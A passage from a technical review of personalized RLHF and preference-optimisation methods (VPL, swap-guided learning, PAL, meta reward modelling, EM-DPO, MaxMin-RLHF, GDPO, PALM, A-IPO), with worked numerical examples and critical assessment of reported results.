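In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL can train without error messages but end up as an ordinary reward model. The encoder outputs nearly the same distribution for every user, and the reward network learns to ignore the latent variable z. This is called posterior collapse, a familiar failure of models trained with an evidence lower bound.

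Kim and Kim suggest two causes. Comparisons of long texts are noisy and hard to compress into one vector, so early in training z is mostly noise and the reward network learns to ignore it. The reward network also receives the full prompt and response, so it can predict many choices without knowing the user. Once z is useless, the encoder can reduce its KL penalty to zero by returning the prior. In the toy example, the model would then have a loss of 0.69 per comparison and no KL penalty.

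They diagnose collapse by swapping the winner and loser in each of a user's comparisons, which creates an imaginary user with opposite tastes. A working encoder's output should change in response. On Pets, when the encoder worked, the swap reversed the sign of the mean of z and left the variance unchanged. In a collapsed run, the swap changed neither.

Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning, builds this mirror pattern into training in three ways. Write μ for the encoder's mean, ℓ for the logarithm of its variance, and μ′ and ℓ′ for the same quantities after the swap. The first part adds a loss

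½ (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and η is a small weight. The loss is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances in the same direction.

The second part reshapes the single-peaked normal distribution into one that can have several peaks, using two reversible steps that each shift and rescale z. The encoder supplies an extra vector for these steps, c with the original labels and c′ with the labels swapped. Half their difference, (c − c′)/2, changes sign when the labels are swapped and controls only the shift. Half their sum, (c + c′)/2, stays the same and controls only the scale. This separates information about which responses the user chose from information about what the comparisons contained.

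In the third part, z rescales and shifts the response's embedding instead of being attached to it, so that an uninformative z has little effect on the reward.

Kim and Kim measure collapse by counting active units, the components of z whose mean varies noticeably from user to user. On a four-user UltraFeedback dataset, VPL had no active units at any of the three KL weights they tried, while the swap-guided method kept between 77% and 96% active. With Llama 3.1 8B, the swap-guided method's accuracy was 62.2%, against 57.1% for VPL and 57.4% for the standard reward model. On a two-user dataset, the accuracies were 63.7%, 62.7% and 62.6%, respectively. VPL had 91% of its units active in that run but was only 0.1 points more accurate than the standard model, so a latent that varies between users does not necessarily help to predict their choices.

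These accuracies are not comparable with those of Poddar and colleagues. Kim and Kim's datasets are many times larger, and a pooled model scores 62% on the two-user set, so the users almost certainly agree on some pairs. The KL weights also differ. Poddar and colleagues set theirs to zero on UltraFeedback, which leaves only the first term of the lower bound and removes the reward for returning the prior. But a small weight does not reliably prevent collapse, since on the two-user set VPL collapsed at the smallest weight tested and not at one ten times larger.

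The first two parts of the remedy, the reshaping step and the mirror loss, work best together. Adding the mirror loss to the reshaping step raised accuracy from 59.1% to 62.1%. The third part helped most when labels were unreliable. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a smaller model scored 61.4% with it and 58.1% without it. But with only two to four comparisons per user, the remedy's advantage over a standard reward model shrank from about 4.5 percentage points to 1.2.

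### Users as mixtures

PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, has no encoder to collapse. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, start from an old idea in psychology: each person has an ideal point in a space of possible options and prefers whichever option is closer to it. PAL learns a small number K of prototype points and places every user at a weighted average of them:

a_u = w_1 p_1 + … + w_K p_K

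The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If length is the space's only dimension and the prototypes are at 50 and 350 words, a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal length of 140 words. The 53-word necklace answer is 87 words from that ideal and the 356-word one is 216 words from it, so PAL predicts that the user prefers the short answer.

In PAL itself, a neural network learns the space in which distances match people's judgements. A second version lets the prototypes depend on the prompt, so it can represent a user who wants brief answers about trains and detailed ones about medicine. All users share the network and the prototypes, and only the K weights are specific to each user. For a new user, PAL freezes the shared parts and fits the weights to a few labels, or starts from the average user if there are none. The weights are easy to interpret, but a mixture cannot go beyond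 its prototypes, so someone who wanted 600 words would be placed at 350.

Chen and colleagues report accuracy competitive with strong baselines on summaries, generated images and a partly synthetic set of personas. They also found that existing datasets understate how much people's preferences differ, because rigid instructions to annotators remove the differences.

### Learning a good starting point

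Fitting even a few weights from scratch is unreliable when a person has labelled only a handful of pairs. Meta reward modelling, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, propose, trains the starting point as well. Its reward is a weighted sum of shared base rewards, two in the main experiments:

r_u(x, y) = w_1 φ_1(x, y) + w_2 φ_2(x, y)

Every user starts with the same weights w_0, and one gradient step on that user's labels adjusts them. As an invented example, let φ_1 score brevity and φ_2 thoroughness, so that the short necklace answer scores (1, 0) and the long one (0, 1). With starting weights of (0.5, 0.5), both answers get the same reward. If the user picks the short answer, a step of size 1 moves the weights to (1, 0), and the predicted probability of choosing the short answer rises from 50% to 73%.

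During training, the program takes this step with 10% of a user's labels and measures the loss on the other 90%. It then changes w_0 and the base rewards so that the same small step would have reduced that loss more. Users whose loss stays high after the step get extra weight, so that the method does not neglect people with unusual tastes.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of real people's preferences. The first, PRISM, contains conversations with language models. After filtering, it had 1,287 participants with about six conversations each. In the second, 40 annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers kept half the people out of training, then adapted the reward model to them using half of their conversations in PRISM and 50 labelled pairs per person in the Reddit dataset.

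| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 training pairs per user |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| VPL | 64.3% | 67.6% |
| PAL | 61.5% | 64.5% |
| Meta reward modelling, older embeddings | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Meta reward modelling, newer embeddings | 65.3% | 69.6% |

The fairest comparison uses the standard model with the older embeddings, since most of the rival methods used them. In that comparison, personalisation adds half a point on PRISM and one point on Reddit. The large gains on simulated users do not appear with these real users, either because their preferences overlap more or because a few labels provide less information about a person than about an artificial rule.

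In an ablation on PRISM, training the weights separately for each user instead of learning a starting point lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 63.1%. Removing the extra weight on difficult users lowered accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users seen in training only from 37.9% to 37.5%, well within the variation between runs. Some of the individual scores below 50% will be bad luck, because each person had few test comparisons.

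### Writing a user's choices into the model

The simplest way to personalise a reward model is to put the user's past comparisons in its prompt, with labels showing which response the user chose. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether reward models trained this way use the labels. They reversed past labels without changing the texts, in cases where the reversal should also reverse the correct prediction. The models changed only 14% of the predictions they had originally got right. One model reached 97% accuracy on its training data but 53% on new pairs, so it was probably relying on incidental cues in the past texts rather than on the user's choices.

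Wang, Zhao and colleagues instead write the labels into the model through test-time training, which changes a few of a model's weights while it is in use. These "fast weights" are matrices W in some of the network's layers. For each past comparison, let k_w and k_l be the network's internal activations at the end of the chosen and rejected responses, and let v be a direction associated with high reward. The update is

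W ← W + η · v (k_w − k_l)ᵀ

where η is the step size. When the model later scores a response with activations k, the update changes its output along v in proportion to (k_w − k_l) · k. A response that resembles the user's past choices gains reward, and one that resembles the rejected responses loses it.

Suppose there are two activations, and the chosen short answer has k_w = (1, 0) while the rejected long answer has k_l = (0, 1). A new short answer with k = (0.9, 0.2) then gets a correction proportional to 0.7, and a new long answer with k = (0.1, 0.8) gets one proportional to −0.7. Reversing the label reverses both corrections, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues prove that this holds in general for a network with one adapted layer. In the full models, reversing the labels changed 78% of the originally correct predictions. The method calculates each update from a formula, without another round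 of training.

Using four labelled pairs per user and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, test-time training correctly predicted 75.4% of choices on two-user UltraFeedback, 64.0% on the four-user version and 61.3% on PersonalLLM, whose simulated users are different blends of ten reward models. On the same tests, the standard model scored 49.9%, 58.4% and 48.8%, and meta reward modelling scored 69.6%, 59.4% and 58.2%. VPL scored 50.2% on the two-user set, far below the 74.8% in its original paper. This gap suggests that VPL is sensitive to its set-up, but it does not show that the original result was wrong, because the language model, the number of earlier choices and the data processing all differed. All the users in this study were simulated, although 20 of the 120 in the PersonalLLM test did not appear in training.

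The methods divide the work between shared and personal parts as follows:

| Method | Shared by all users | Fitted or inferred for one user | Labels per user in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | Encoder and reward network | Distribution over z | 1–4 on Pets, 2–8 on UltraFeedback |
| Swap-guided learning | Encoder, reshaping steps and reward network | Reshaped distribution over z | Up to 8 |
| PAL | Map of responses and prototypes | Mixing weights | About 3 conversations or 50 pairs for new users, in the tests by Cai and colleagues |
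| Meta reward modelling | Base rewards and starting weights | Adjusted weights | The same as for PAL |
| Test-time training | Language model and starting fast weights | Updated fast weights | 4 |

### When users are diverse enough to learn from

Sharing parts between users assumes that one person's labels help to predict another's. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks when a learner can work out the shared part well enough to recommend the right response to each user. The setting resembles meta reward modelling. Each user's reward is

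R_u(x, y) = λ_u · φ(x, y)

where φ is an unknown list of J features shared by everyone and λ_u holds the user's weights. The learner knows who gave each label. Its regret is the difference, for that user, between the reward of the best response and the reward of the one it ranks first.

Suppose the learner has the users' weights nearly right but the features wrong by g(x, y). This error shifts user u's reward by λ_u · g(x, y). If the shift is close to zero for every user, the labels can hardly expose the mistake. Kang's diversity condition concerns errors that would lead to worse recommendations. For these, the average of

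(λ_u · g(x, y))²

over users, prompts and responses must not come arbitrarily close to zero. In other words, every feature error that matters must show up in somebody's choices. The condition is sure to hold if the users' weight vectors span all J dimensions, which takes at least J users with sufficiently different tastes.

When the condition holds, a simple learner that repeatedly fits all the labels so far keeps its total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. With a fixed dataset, the number of labels needed for an average regret of ε grows only with log(1/ε), so each tenfold reduction in average regret requires the same number of extra labels. When the condition fails, total regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of interactions. This result covers learners whose sampling probabilities stay within a fixed factor of the reference model's. Kang therefore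 calls diversity both necessary and sufficient.

The theorem assumes a finite set of users whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to several options. The true rewards must belong to the family of models that the learner searches, and this family must be closed, bounded and continuous. For every user and almost every prompt, one response must beat all others by at least a fixed margin.

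These assumptions may make the diversity condition redundant. An error that hardly changes any user's rewards cannot overturn a recommendation that leads by a fixed margin, and because the family is closed and bounded, this argument seems to extend to every case at once. The condition would then always hold, and the result about its failure would never apply. Kang states the bound for fixed datasets without the diversity condition. The claim that diversity is necessary is therefore less secure than the claim that learning can be efficient when every user has a clear favourite.

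In a simulation with ten users and ten features, regret stopped accumulating well before the halfway point of 400,000 rounds. Those users satisfied the diversity condition, so the simulation does not show what happens without it. The theorem also does not cover users outside the training population. If nobody in that population cares whether an answer is formal, the learner can ignore formality without any regret, but it will then have no feature for describing a later user who does care.

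## How can preference optimisation serve groups whose membership is unknown?

A developer may suspect that annotators fall into groups without knowing who belongs to which. If the data record which labels came from the same person, an algorithm can infer the groups from patterns in people's choices and train a policy for each. The methods in this section differ mostly in how they determine what to show a new user whose group is unknown.

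### Inferring types and training policies in turn

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) assumes that every annotator belongs to one of K hidden types. Its method, EM-DPO, uses expectation–maximisation (EM) to learn a policy for each type without knowing in advance who belongs to which. It alternates between two steps. One applies Bayes' rule to the current policies to estimate which type each annotator probably belongs to, and the other uses these estimates to update each type's policy with DPO.

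The first calculation gives annotator u a probability of being type k:

γ(u, k) = η_k P_k(u) / ( η_1 P_1(u) + … + η_K P_K(u) )

Here η_k is the current estimate of type k's share of the population. P_k(u) is the probability of all the annotator's choices under policy k, calculated as the product of the DPO probabilities σ( r̂_k(x, y_w) − r̂_k(x, y_l) ).

Suppose types A and B are equally common, and an annotator has made three choices. Policy A gives each choice a probability of 0.8, and policy B gives each 0.3. The probability that the annotator is type A is then 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.3³) = 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.027), or 95%. It would have been 73% after only the first choice, and 67% if the third choice had gone the other way.

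The second calculation trains each policy on everyone's pairs, weighted by these probabilities. Policy k minimises the sum of

−γ(u, k) · log σ( r̂_k(x, y_w) − r̂_k(x, y_l) )

The annotator's three pairs therefore get a weight of 0.95 in policy A's training and 0.05 in policy B's. The algorithm re-estimates each type's share as the average of its probabilities over all annotators. It then recalculates the probabilities with the new policies and repeats these steps. Chidambaram and colleagues ran five rounds.

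The K policies begin as copies of the reference model. Identical policies would give every annotator the same probabilities and stay identical, so the researchers start from a rough grouping of annotators based on the texts each one preferred. EM is sensitive to this starting point and can settle on a poor grouping. The developer must also choose K. In both of the paper's experiments, validation data pointed to four types, although one of the simulated populations had only three.

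The main experiment simulated 1,500 annotators from four countries, each answering 32 opinion-poll questions according to the real distribution of answers in their country. The language model was Mistral 7B. For each country, the researchers evaluated whichever of the trained policies suited it best:

| Country | Share of annotators | Ordinary DPO | EM-DPO | Separate DPO with true country labels |
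|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 15% | 68.1% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia | 20% | 73.2% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Mexico | 30% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan | 35% | 75.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

The smallest group gained the most accuracy, but two of the four groups did slightly better with ordinary DPO, and the unweighted average rose by less than half a point. EM-DPO also had larger reward margins than the models trained with true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues take this as a sign that EM-DPO found structure within countries, but the larger margins may only reflect more confident policies, since accuracy was not consistently higher.

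*RE-PO* (2025) also uses EM, but to infer whether each label is correct. It estimates an annotator's reliability as the average probability that their labels are right. Suppose an annotator with an estimated reliability of 70% picks a response with a predicted 20% chance of winning. The probability that this label is correct is 0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 37%. Reducing the label's weight is appropriate if the annotator is careless, but RE-PO would also do this to someone with settled minority tastes, whereas EM-DPO would try to give that person a policy.

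### Why a third option helps

EM-DPO can separate types only if the labels contain enough information. In the version published in 2026, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one comparison between two responses from each annotator is not enough, even with infinitely many annotators, but that one choice among three responses is enough under certain conditions.

Take a short, a medium and a long response with length scores of −1, 0 and 1, and let each person's reward be a personal weight times the score. In one population, half the people have a weight of 2 and half a weight of −2. In another, everyone has a weight of 0 and doesn't care about length. Every comparison of two responses splits evenly in both populations, because the two halves of the first cancel out. Choices among all three responses do not:

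| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half want short, half want long | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Nobody cares about length | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Few people in the divided population choose the medium response, since it is nobody's favourite. A 2012 theorem from econometrics proves the general case. It assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that the responses vary enough in those features, and that what people see does not depend on their type. It also assumes that the distribution of people's weights on those features does not have extremely heavy tails.

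The theorem recovers the mix of preferences in the population, but not what a particular person wants. Chidambaram and colleagues show that many varied comparisons by the same person would be enough to learn that, but the number needed grows with the number of parameters in the reward. Their proof also assumes that the person's exact choice probabilities are known, and estimating those would require asking the same questions repeatedly. Adding a third response also does not replace a "neither" button. Saravanan and colleagues point out that EM-DPO's result concerns lasting differences between people, whereas they also ask whether a forced choice is hiding indifference.

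To test the theory, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice of a phrase that suited them, such as "act wild and crazy". With three options instead of two, EM-DPO's accuracy rose from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposites and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other. For the third personality it fell from 65.1% to 63.4%, while ordinary DPO reached 66.6%. Policies trained with the true types reached between 71% and 77%, so EM-DPO still missed most of the possible gain for the opposites. Part of the improvement may come from the extra information in a choice that rejects two responses, because a simpler clustering method also improved by one or two points.

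Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that discrete types are an approximation, since real preferences probably vary continuously. *MixDPO* (2026) replaces types with a learned distribution over the strength of preferences, which captures how sharply people distinguish between responses rather than which response they favour.

### One policy for several groups

Once a developer has a policy for each type, the probabilities γ can route a returning user to the right one. A new user has no labels to calculate them from. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore combine the policies into one that no group would find much worse than its own. Group k's regret is the average reward it loses by getting policy π instead of its own policy π_k:

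R_k(π) = average of r̂_k under π_k − average of r̂_k under π

The reward r̂_k is the implicit reward of policy π_k, so training requires no separate reward model. The aim is to minimise the largest regret, subject to the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model.

In the less compute-intensive version of the algorithm, all groups start with equal weight. The program trains one policy by weighted DPO for a few batches, measures each group's regret, shifts weight to the groups with the highest regret, and repeats. Another version only chooses how often to use each existing policy, without training a new one. It treats the choice as a game in which one player picks the mixture and an opponent picks the group that fares worst under it.

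On the opinion-poll data, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for picking one of the trained policies at random. On the personality data, the corresponding figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. The improvement over ordinary DPO was large in the first experiment and modest in the second. These figures are based on rewards implied by the trained policies themselves, so they would not reflect any error EM-DPO made about what the groups want.

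Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, protect the worst-off group in another way. They also use EM, but to train a reward model for each group, and they assign every annotator wholly to the likeliest group. An annotator who is 95% likely to be type A and one who is 51% likely count the same. They then look for the policy that maximises

(lowest average reward of any group) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

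At each step, the program finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy in that group's favour.

Minimising regret and maximising the lowest reward can lead to very different policies. Suppose 90% of the people asking about Schrödinger's cat are beginners and 10% are physics students. The students know most of the material, so neither explanation does much for them:

| Group | Reward from everyday picture | Reward from technical version |
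|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 10 | 4 |
| Physics students | 1 | 3 |

Ignoring the penalty, the MaxMin policy always gives the technical version. The students are worse off than the beginners with either version, so only the students' reward affects the choice. Compared with always giving the everyday picture, the students gain 2 and the beginners lose 6. If a policy instead gives the technical version with probability q, the beginners' regret is 6q and the students' is 2(1 − q). The maximum regret is lowest when the two are equal, at q = 1/4. The regret-minimising policy therefore gives the everyday picture three times out of four, and each group has an average regret of 1.5.

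MaxMin also has a weakness because preference labels do not fix the zero point of a reward. Adding 10 to both of the students' rewards would make the beginners the worst-off group, and the MaxMin policy would then always give the everyday picture. A developer therefore has to put the groups' rewards on a common scale before comparing them. Regret does not depend on the zero point because it is a difference between two rewards, but it still depends on how widely each group's rewards are spread.

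Neither method takes account of group size. That protects small minorities, but it would also protect 1% of annotators who consistently rewarded harmful answers, if the algorithm identified them as a group.

### What the majority gives up

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a single reward model cannot serve diverse groups. They prove that the distance between its parameters and those of group u's own reward model is at least

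ε (1 − η_u) / (4D)

where η_u is the group's share of the data and D limits the size of the features. With two groups, ε measures how far apart their preferences are. If one group is ten times larger than the other, the minimum error is ten times greater for the smaller group. A further theorem turns this error into a loss of reward for the group when developers train a policy on the shared reward model. MaxMin also ends with a single policy, so it cannot give every group its favourite response when they conflict. It distributes the loss differently.

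In their tests, GPT-4 played annotators from pairs of groups with different preferences. A single reward model trained on equal numbers from each group predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, the figures were 71.6% and 42.0%, so the model got most of the minority's choices wrong. EM sorted all the simulated annotators into the correct groups by the fourth round.

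The researchers then trained policies from Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 compare their responses with the original model's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won according to each group's preferences. The ratios describe the data behind the single reward model, and group A is the majority at 10:1:

| Pair and group | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 | MaxMin |
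|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, A | 56.0 | 55.1 | 57.5 |
| First pair, B | 52.0 | 45.1 | 60.0 |
| Second pair, A | 53.7 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Second pair, B | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| Third pair, A | 55.9 | 56.0 | 57.8 |
| Third pair, B | 52.6 | 45.0 | 55.6 |

MaxMin beat a single reward model trained at a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority by 10 to 15 points for the minority (group B), with no apparent loss for the majority. Compared with single reward models trained at 2:1 and 6:1, the majority lost at most about one point, but the test had only 50 prompts, so one point is half a prompt. The 10:1 comparison also overstates MaxMin's advantage, because MaxMin's reward models seem to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group. Compared with the single reward model trained with the same balance, group B gained 2 to 8 points.

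A smaller experiment with GPT-2 shows why the majority may lose little. 80% of simulated users wanted film reviews with positive sentiment, and 20% wanted short ones. Neither group cared about the other's preference, so a short, positive review suited everyone. The beginners and physics students do not share a favourite answer, and MaxMin lowers each beginner's reward by 6 points.

### Matching the spread of opinion

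For some questions, a developer may want the model to express each view about as often as people hold it. Ordinary DPO does this poorly because it magnifies majorities, as in the college example. If a model initially gives two opinions equally often and 56% of labels favour the first, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 expresses that opinion 92% of the time.

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, propose Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), which has the model choose a belief before it writes a response. A belief b is a degree of agreement with some position, such as "somewhat good job". The probability of a response becomes

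π(y | x) = sum over b of π(b | x) · π(y | x, b)

GDPO trains the two factors with separate losses. The calibration loss is

KL( π(b | x), p*(b | x) ) − log π(b | x)

where p* is the target distribution. The developer can take p* from a survey or set it by hand for reasons of fairness. The first term is zero when the model's beliefs match the target, and the second teaches the model to write out the belief in words.

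The preference loss is the DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt:

−log σ( β log( π(y_w | x, b) / π_ref(y_w | x, b) ) − β log( π(y_l | x, b) / π_ref(y_l | x, b) ) )

GDPO assigns a pair that prefers praise to criticism and a pair that prefers criticism to praise to different beliefs, so they no longer cancel each other out. Wang and colleagues, who use GDPO as a baseline for A-IPO, point out that it reduces to DPO when there is only one belief category.

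Yao and colleagues built dialogues from international opinion-poll questions and set the targets from answers in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses for each belief. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's beliefs and the target, which is zero when the two match. With Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, the average distances were:

| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
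|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, came before DPO, so DPO made the match worse. The results were in the same order with GPT-2 Large, with distances of about 0.19 for GDPO and 0.37 to 0.48 for DPO. When the researchers trained with each loss separately, the calibration loss closed most of the gap and the preference loss did not narrow it.

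A second test used Amazon reviews of 692 films. The model predicted a star rating for a film and then wrote a review to match. GDPO again came closest to the real distribution of ratings.

These distances describe the beliefs the model predicts, not the opinions in its finished responses. According to GPT-4o, only 57% to 59% of the Pythia model's responses contained the belief it had just predicted. That was better than DPO's 39% to 47%, but the opinions people read could still be distributed differently from the predicted beliefs.

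GDPO does not discover hidden groups. Both datasets included beliefs, as poll answers or star ratings, but ordinary preference data seldom do. When beliefs are missing, Yao and colleagues suggest detecting the stance of each response automatically or treating beliefs as latent variables. GDPO also needs a separate model for each population whose opinions it is meant to match.

### How many policies are enough?

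*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* compares moving from one policy to several with moving from electing one winner to electing many or personalising the result. More policies take more resources to train, store and check. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) ask how few policies would serve everyone almost as well as giving each person their own.

They describe a user by weights w_1, …, w_d on d known reward functions, such as helpfulness and brevity. Let J_w(π) be the weighted average reward of policy π, less any penalty for leaving the reference model, and let opt_w be the highest value that any policy can reach. A set of policies is an adequate portfolio if, for every possible w, it contains some policy with

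J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε) opt_w − δ

The numbers ε and δ are the proportional and absolute losses that the developer will accept.

The PALM algorithm places a grid over the space of weights but doesn't train a policy at every point. For any fixed policy, J_w is linear in the weights, so opt_w, the best value any policy can reach, is convex. Its value between two points therefore cannot exceed the straight line joining the values at those points. Suppose the best value is 0.8 for a user who cares only about helpfulness and 0.6 for one who cares only about brevity. A user who weights the two equally can then get at most 0.7. If an existing policy already gives that user 0.68, it is within 3% of the best possible, and PALM doesn't need to train another. Once the whole grid is covered, PALM removes policies that the others make redundant.

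Kim and colleagues prove that the portfolio contains at most

d · ( 2 + (6/μ) log(1/α) )^(d − 1)

policies, where μ and α set the proportional and absolute precision. The limit does not depend on the number of users, but it is very loose. With two rewards, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it allows 557 policies for a proportional loss of up to 20% plus an absolute loss. With four rewards it allows about 86 million. Far fewer were enough in the experiments. "Shortfall" in the table is the largest proportional loss for any of the test weights, compared with a policy optimised for those weights:

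| Task | Rewards | Policies optimised | Policies kept | PALM's shortfall | Shortfall with evenly spaced weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 2 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Safety | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| General assistant | 3 | 14 | 6 | under 0.01% | 1.0% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

On HelpSteer, a dataset for training helpful assistants, the grid had 14,911 points, so PALM avoided more than 99.9% of the possible training runs. The right number of policies depends on how much the rewards conflict. A single policy fell at most 7.8% short on the mathematics task but 44% short on the safety task, where a second policy cut the shortfall to 5.4%.

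Evenly spaced reward weights can add a redundant model to the portfolio. For example, when asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the safety model gave nearly the same answer with equal weights as with all the weight on one reward. PALM's weights of 0.70 and 0.30 produced a clearly different answer.

The results cover between 20 and 200 sampled weightings per task, not every possible user. The safety and assistant experiments combined existing models while generating text, so PALM saved no training there. More importantly, the portfolio guarantees nothing to users who care about a quality that no reward function measures. It also doesn't identify which policy a user needs, though Kim and colleagues suggest offering the portfolio as a menu.

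### Three aims that recommend different answers

GDPO tries to match the spread of opinion. MaxMin and regret minimisation protect the group that would otherwise do worst, while separate policies give each group its own response. The Schrödinger's cat example shows how far apart these aims can be. The first row adds the single policy with the highest average reward, which Shirali and colleagues treat as the ideal when everyone must share one:

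| Aim | Who gets the everyday picture | Beginners' reward | Students' reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average, one policy | Everyone | 10 | 1 | 9.1 |
| Match the 90–10 split | Anyone, 90% of the time | 9.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Smallest worst regret | Anyone, 75% of the time | 8.5 | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| Highest worst reward | Nobody | 4 | 3 | 3.9 |
| Own response for each group | Beginners only | 10 | 3 | 9.3 |

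Matching the spread makes sense for simulating a survey or showing the range of views on a contested question. It is poorly suited to explaining physics, because it randomly gives one beginner in ten the technical version and nine students in ten the everyday one.

Giving each group its own response is best for everyone in the table, but only if the developer knows which group each user belongs to. Mistaking a beginner for a student lowers the reward by 6, while the opposite mistake lowers it by 2, so the technical version has the higher expected reward only when the user is more than 75% likely to be a student. Suppose students make a certain kind of choice 80% of the time and beginners 30% of the time. Because only one user in ten is a student, three such choices in a row raise the probability to 68%, so the everyday picture still has the higher expected reward. A fourth raises it to 85%,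 which favours the technical version.

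## Does inferring the intent behind each prompt improve preference optimisation?

A prompt often contains clues about what its writer wants, and a model can use them even without any record of that person's earlier choices. In Adaptive Intent-driven Preference Optimization (A-IPO), a variant of DPO, Wang and colleagues train a separate module to infer an intent from these clues and pass it to the policy. On two small language models, A-IPO scored higher than DPO and GDPO on nearly every measure. Inferring the intent seems to add roughly 3 to 10 percentage points on the main tests. Some of the reported gains are much larger, but they have other causes. The paper's main theorem does not explain any of the gains.

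### From a prompt to an intent

One of the paper's examples is the question "Which drink most-likely caused Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease?" A-IPO handles it as follows:

1. A language model picks out the key elements, which here are the drink, Ali Khalid and fatty liver disease.
2. It lists eight to ten possible values for each element. For the drink, these include beer, wine and soft drinks. For the name, they include Muslim, Asian and male.
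3. It revises the lists, removing far-fetched values and marking guesses about religion, region or identity as uncertain.
4. It writes three to five short reasoning steps and a main intent, with secondary intents if there are any.
5. A search program retrieves related passages from Wikipedia, and a fact-checking model called ANAH-v2 checks the combined text. Only sentences that it judges true go forward.
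6. A classifier reads the result and gives a probability to each intent on a fixed list.
7. A table of learned vectors turns these probabilities into a single vector z, and the policy writes its response from the prompt and z.

The classifier is BERT-base, a small language model used here to sort texts into categories. It is trained on prompts labelled with their intents, so the intent is unknown only when the trained system receives a new prompt. EM-DPO, by contrast, must find its types without labels.

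The paper's main text and appendix describe this classifier differently. In the main text, it makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each intent, so one prompt can have several. In the appendix, the probabilities add up to 1, and each training prompt has exactly one correct intent. The first design could assign high probabilities to two readings of an ambiguous prompt, whereas the second has to split the probability between them.

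Fact-checking helps with only part of the problem. Wikipedia may confirm that fatty liver disease has several causes, but it doesn't show what Ali Khalid drinks or what the person asking wants to know.

### Three parts of one loss

Write I for an intent and q(I | x) for the module's distribution over intents, given the prompt x. For one preference pair, the published loss is the average over q of

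−log σ( m(I) ) − λ [ sim(y_w, I) − sim(y_l, I) ]

plus a penalty of

γ · KL( q(I | x) ‖ p(I) )

The first part is the DPO loss with the intent added to the prompt, much as GDPO adds a belief, so the policy can learn different preferences for different intents. The resulting margin is m(I).

In the second part, sim(y, I) measures how well a response matches the intent. Wang and colleagues do not specify the measure. The loss falls when the preferred response matches the intent better than the rejected one does, and λ sets the size of this effect. They tried λ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5.

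The third part penalises the module for departing from a prior p(I), which does not depend on the prompt. If the prior were uniform over 231 intents, the number in the paper's largest benchmark, assigning all the probability to one of them would give a KL divergence of log 231, or about 5.4. The researchers multiply this divergence by γ, which they set to 0 or 0.01, so the penalty would be at most about 0.054, too small to do much to stop the module from assigning nearly all the probability to one intent.

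Wang and colleagues derive the loss from an evidence lower bound, as Poddar and colleagues did for variational preference learning. That method's encoder takes a user's earlier choices as input, whereas A-IPO's module takes only the prompt and material derived from it.

### What the theorems prove

The main theoretical result concerns a version of the loss with the similarity term inside the logistic function. The probability of the observed label is then

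σ( m + b ), where b = λ [ sim(y_w, I) − sim(y_l, I) ]

If the preferred response matches the intent better, b is positive, so σ(m + b) is greater than σ(m). Suppose the policy's margin is 0, λ is 0.5 and the similarities differ by 0.6. The bonus b is then 0.3, the predicted probability rises from 50% to 57%, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55. The policy hasn't changed and would still write the same responses. The theorem is correct, but it proves only that adding a positive number to a logit raises the probability.

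The average loss over a dataset can rise with λ even when the average similarity difference is positive or zero, contrary to another of Wang and colleagues' conclusions. For example, in a dataset of two pairs with margins of 3 and 0, the preferred response might match the intent better by 0.5 in the first pair and worse by 0.4 in the second, so the average difference is slightly positive. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 then raises the average loss from 0.37 to 0.42. The policy had already ranked the first pair confidently, so the bonus there barely reduces the loss, while the penalty on the second pair increases it much more.

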